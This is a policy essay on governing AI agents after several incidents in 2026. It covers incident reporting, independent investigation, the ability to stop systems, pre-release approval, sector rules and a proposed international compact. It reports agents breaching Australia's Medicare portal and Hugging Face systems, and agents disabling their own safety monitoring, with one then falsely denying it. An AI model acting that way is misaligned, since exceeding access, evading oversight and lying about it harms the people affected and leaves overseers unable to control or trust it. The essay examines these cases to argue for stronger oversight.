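By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Publishing them helps other developers look for the same faults. But readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases unless OpenAI also says how many tasks its agents did. They also can't conclude that OpenAI's agents are worse than those of a rival that publishes nothing. A company that expects people to make that comparison has a reason not to publish its own cases.

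Voluntary reporting can be slow. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). For about three months, officials could not look for stolen data, close the security gap or warn other agencies that used similar software. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

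Existing laws might not have prevented this delay. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but its definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach with minor effects would probably fall outside it. The EU's rules require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to European authorities, which does little to help an agency in Canberra. Under both sets of rules, a deadline helps only after the company has noticed the incident.

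A better rule would require the developer to tell whoever was affected as soon as it learns of an incident, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. The full explanation could follow weeks later. Near misses need different treatment because outsiders won't discover most of them. Pilots can report mistakes in confidence to an agency that can't punish them, and AI engineers could have a similar channel.

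Someone independent also has to investigate incidents. In July 2026 METR outlined what outside researchers would need to find out after an AI agent acts against people's intentions, and what access they might need. But outside researchers can only ask a company for its records, while American air accident investigators can demand the records they need. The United States has no equivalent body for AI.

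### Correcting and stopping a system

Developers correct their own models, and nobody outside routinely checks that a correction worked. An outside assessor could test the repair in the Medicare case by giving the agent many similar tasks and counting how often it still enters systems without permission. By the rule of three, 300 tasks without a breach would show only that the rate is below 1%, and a rate near that limit would be too high for an agent that does thousands of tasks a day.

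Good information doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew before 1986 that the rubber seals on the space shuttle's boosters could fail in the cold, but Challenger launched on a cold morning and exploded. Kroll and colleagues argue that in most such disasters, people knew of the danger and their organisation failed to act. They recommend senior safety staff and rewards for habitual critics. Those measures would help, but critics also need access to someone with the authority to stop a system.

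Few people outside an AI company can stop one of its systems today. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee can delay a release. The European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the EU market. The FDA can act against a faulty medical device, but not easily against a general chatbot that patients use for medical advice. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can't stop a system themselves, but a critical report may persuade someone who has the power to do so.

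People should be able to stop an AI system without its cooperation. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent should therefore have no access to the software that can stop it.

Whoever stops a system also needs something to put in its place. A ministry that has kept the previous version, or some nurses who can do the work, can withdraw an update with little disruption even if the alarm proves false. Without either, it will hesitate even when the alarm is real. A ministry could test its fallback by switching the system off for an hour every few months.

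### Approval before release

Three major proposals in the US Congress, none of them law, would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

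The case for requiring a regulator's approval before release is strongest where mistakes can't be undone. For example, nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A company racing its rivals is also badly placed to judge its own product. Requiring approval would probably slow the release of more capable models, though not necessarily their development inside companies. It should improve reliability on whatever the regulator tests. But tests before release can't show that rare failures are rare enough, so approval without later monitoring could give people false confidence.

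Fairness would improve only if the regulator checked for it. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, for example, will not show that it misinterprets Swahili.

The cost of approval could also reduce AI's reach. If an application costs $10 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of a year's revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. Requiring evidence in every language has a similar effect. If the tests for one language cost $500,000, they cost one cent per person for a language with 50 million users and $10 per person for one with 50,000. Developers may leave the small language out. Regulators could exempt models that are too weak to be dangerous, and governments could pay for tests in small languages.

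### Resilience and sector rules

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, would rather prepare society for failures than restrict who can build powerful models. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly where errors have serious consequences. This would leave time to make rules for particular uses, such as medicine or hiring. They recommend better computer security, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They warn that strict licensing would leave a few companies in control, so a flaw in one company's model would affect people everywhere.

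This approach would slow AI progress least and probably spread access furthest, since small companies could compete and clinics could keep using cheap models they run themselves. Its effect on reliability and fairness would vary by sector. Medicine has regulators who understand trials, and hiring has laws against discrimination, but many other uses have neither. Countries also differ in how well they enforce rules, as aviation shows, so people in poorer countries might get wide access with little protection.

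The incidents of 2026 are a problem for this position. Hugging Face and the Australian government had not adopted the agents that broke into their systems, so slow adoption did not protect them, and no sector-specific rule obviously covered the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the direct harm in Australia was minor and that better security, which they recommend, might have prevented it. That reply is fair for attacks that good security can stop, but less convincing if agents improve faster than hospitals and small agencies can update their software. METR's finding about the speed of progress makes this more likely.

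### International principles

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Burnham has indicated that this agreement should come before a British law on AI.

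Principles alone would hardly slow the growth of AI capabilities, and they would improve reliability only if countries enforced them. The Compact could achieve more with a specific promise, such as requiring governments to pass on incident reports within days. Under that rule, Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach from American officials, if OpenAI had told them. But the countries most likely to sign are probably those that already take the risks seriously, and a developer could move its work to a country that had not signed.

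The effect on reach and fairness depends on who takes part. South Africa is the only African country with its own seat in the G20, though the African Union also has one. Smaller countries could gain a lot from shared checks. If fifty countries each required their own $10 million assessment of the medical system, the developer would pay $500 million and might skip the poorest countries. If they accepted one assessment and added local tests in their own languages, far more of them could afford careful checks. But a ministry that accepts another country's approval also accepts much of that country's judgment about which errors matter most, a judgment in which its own patients had no say.
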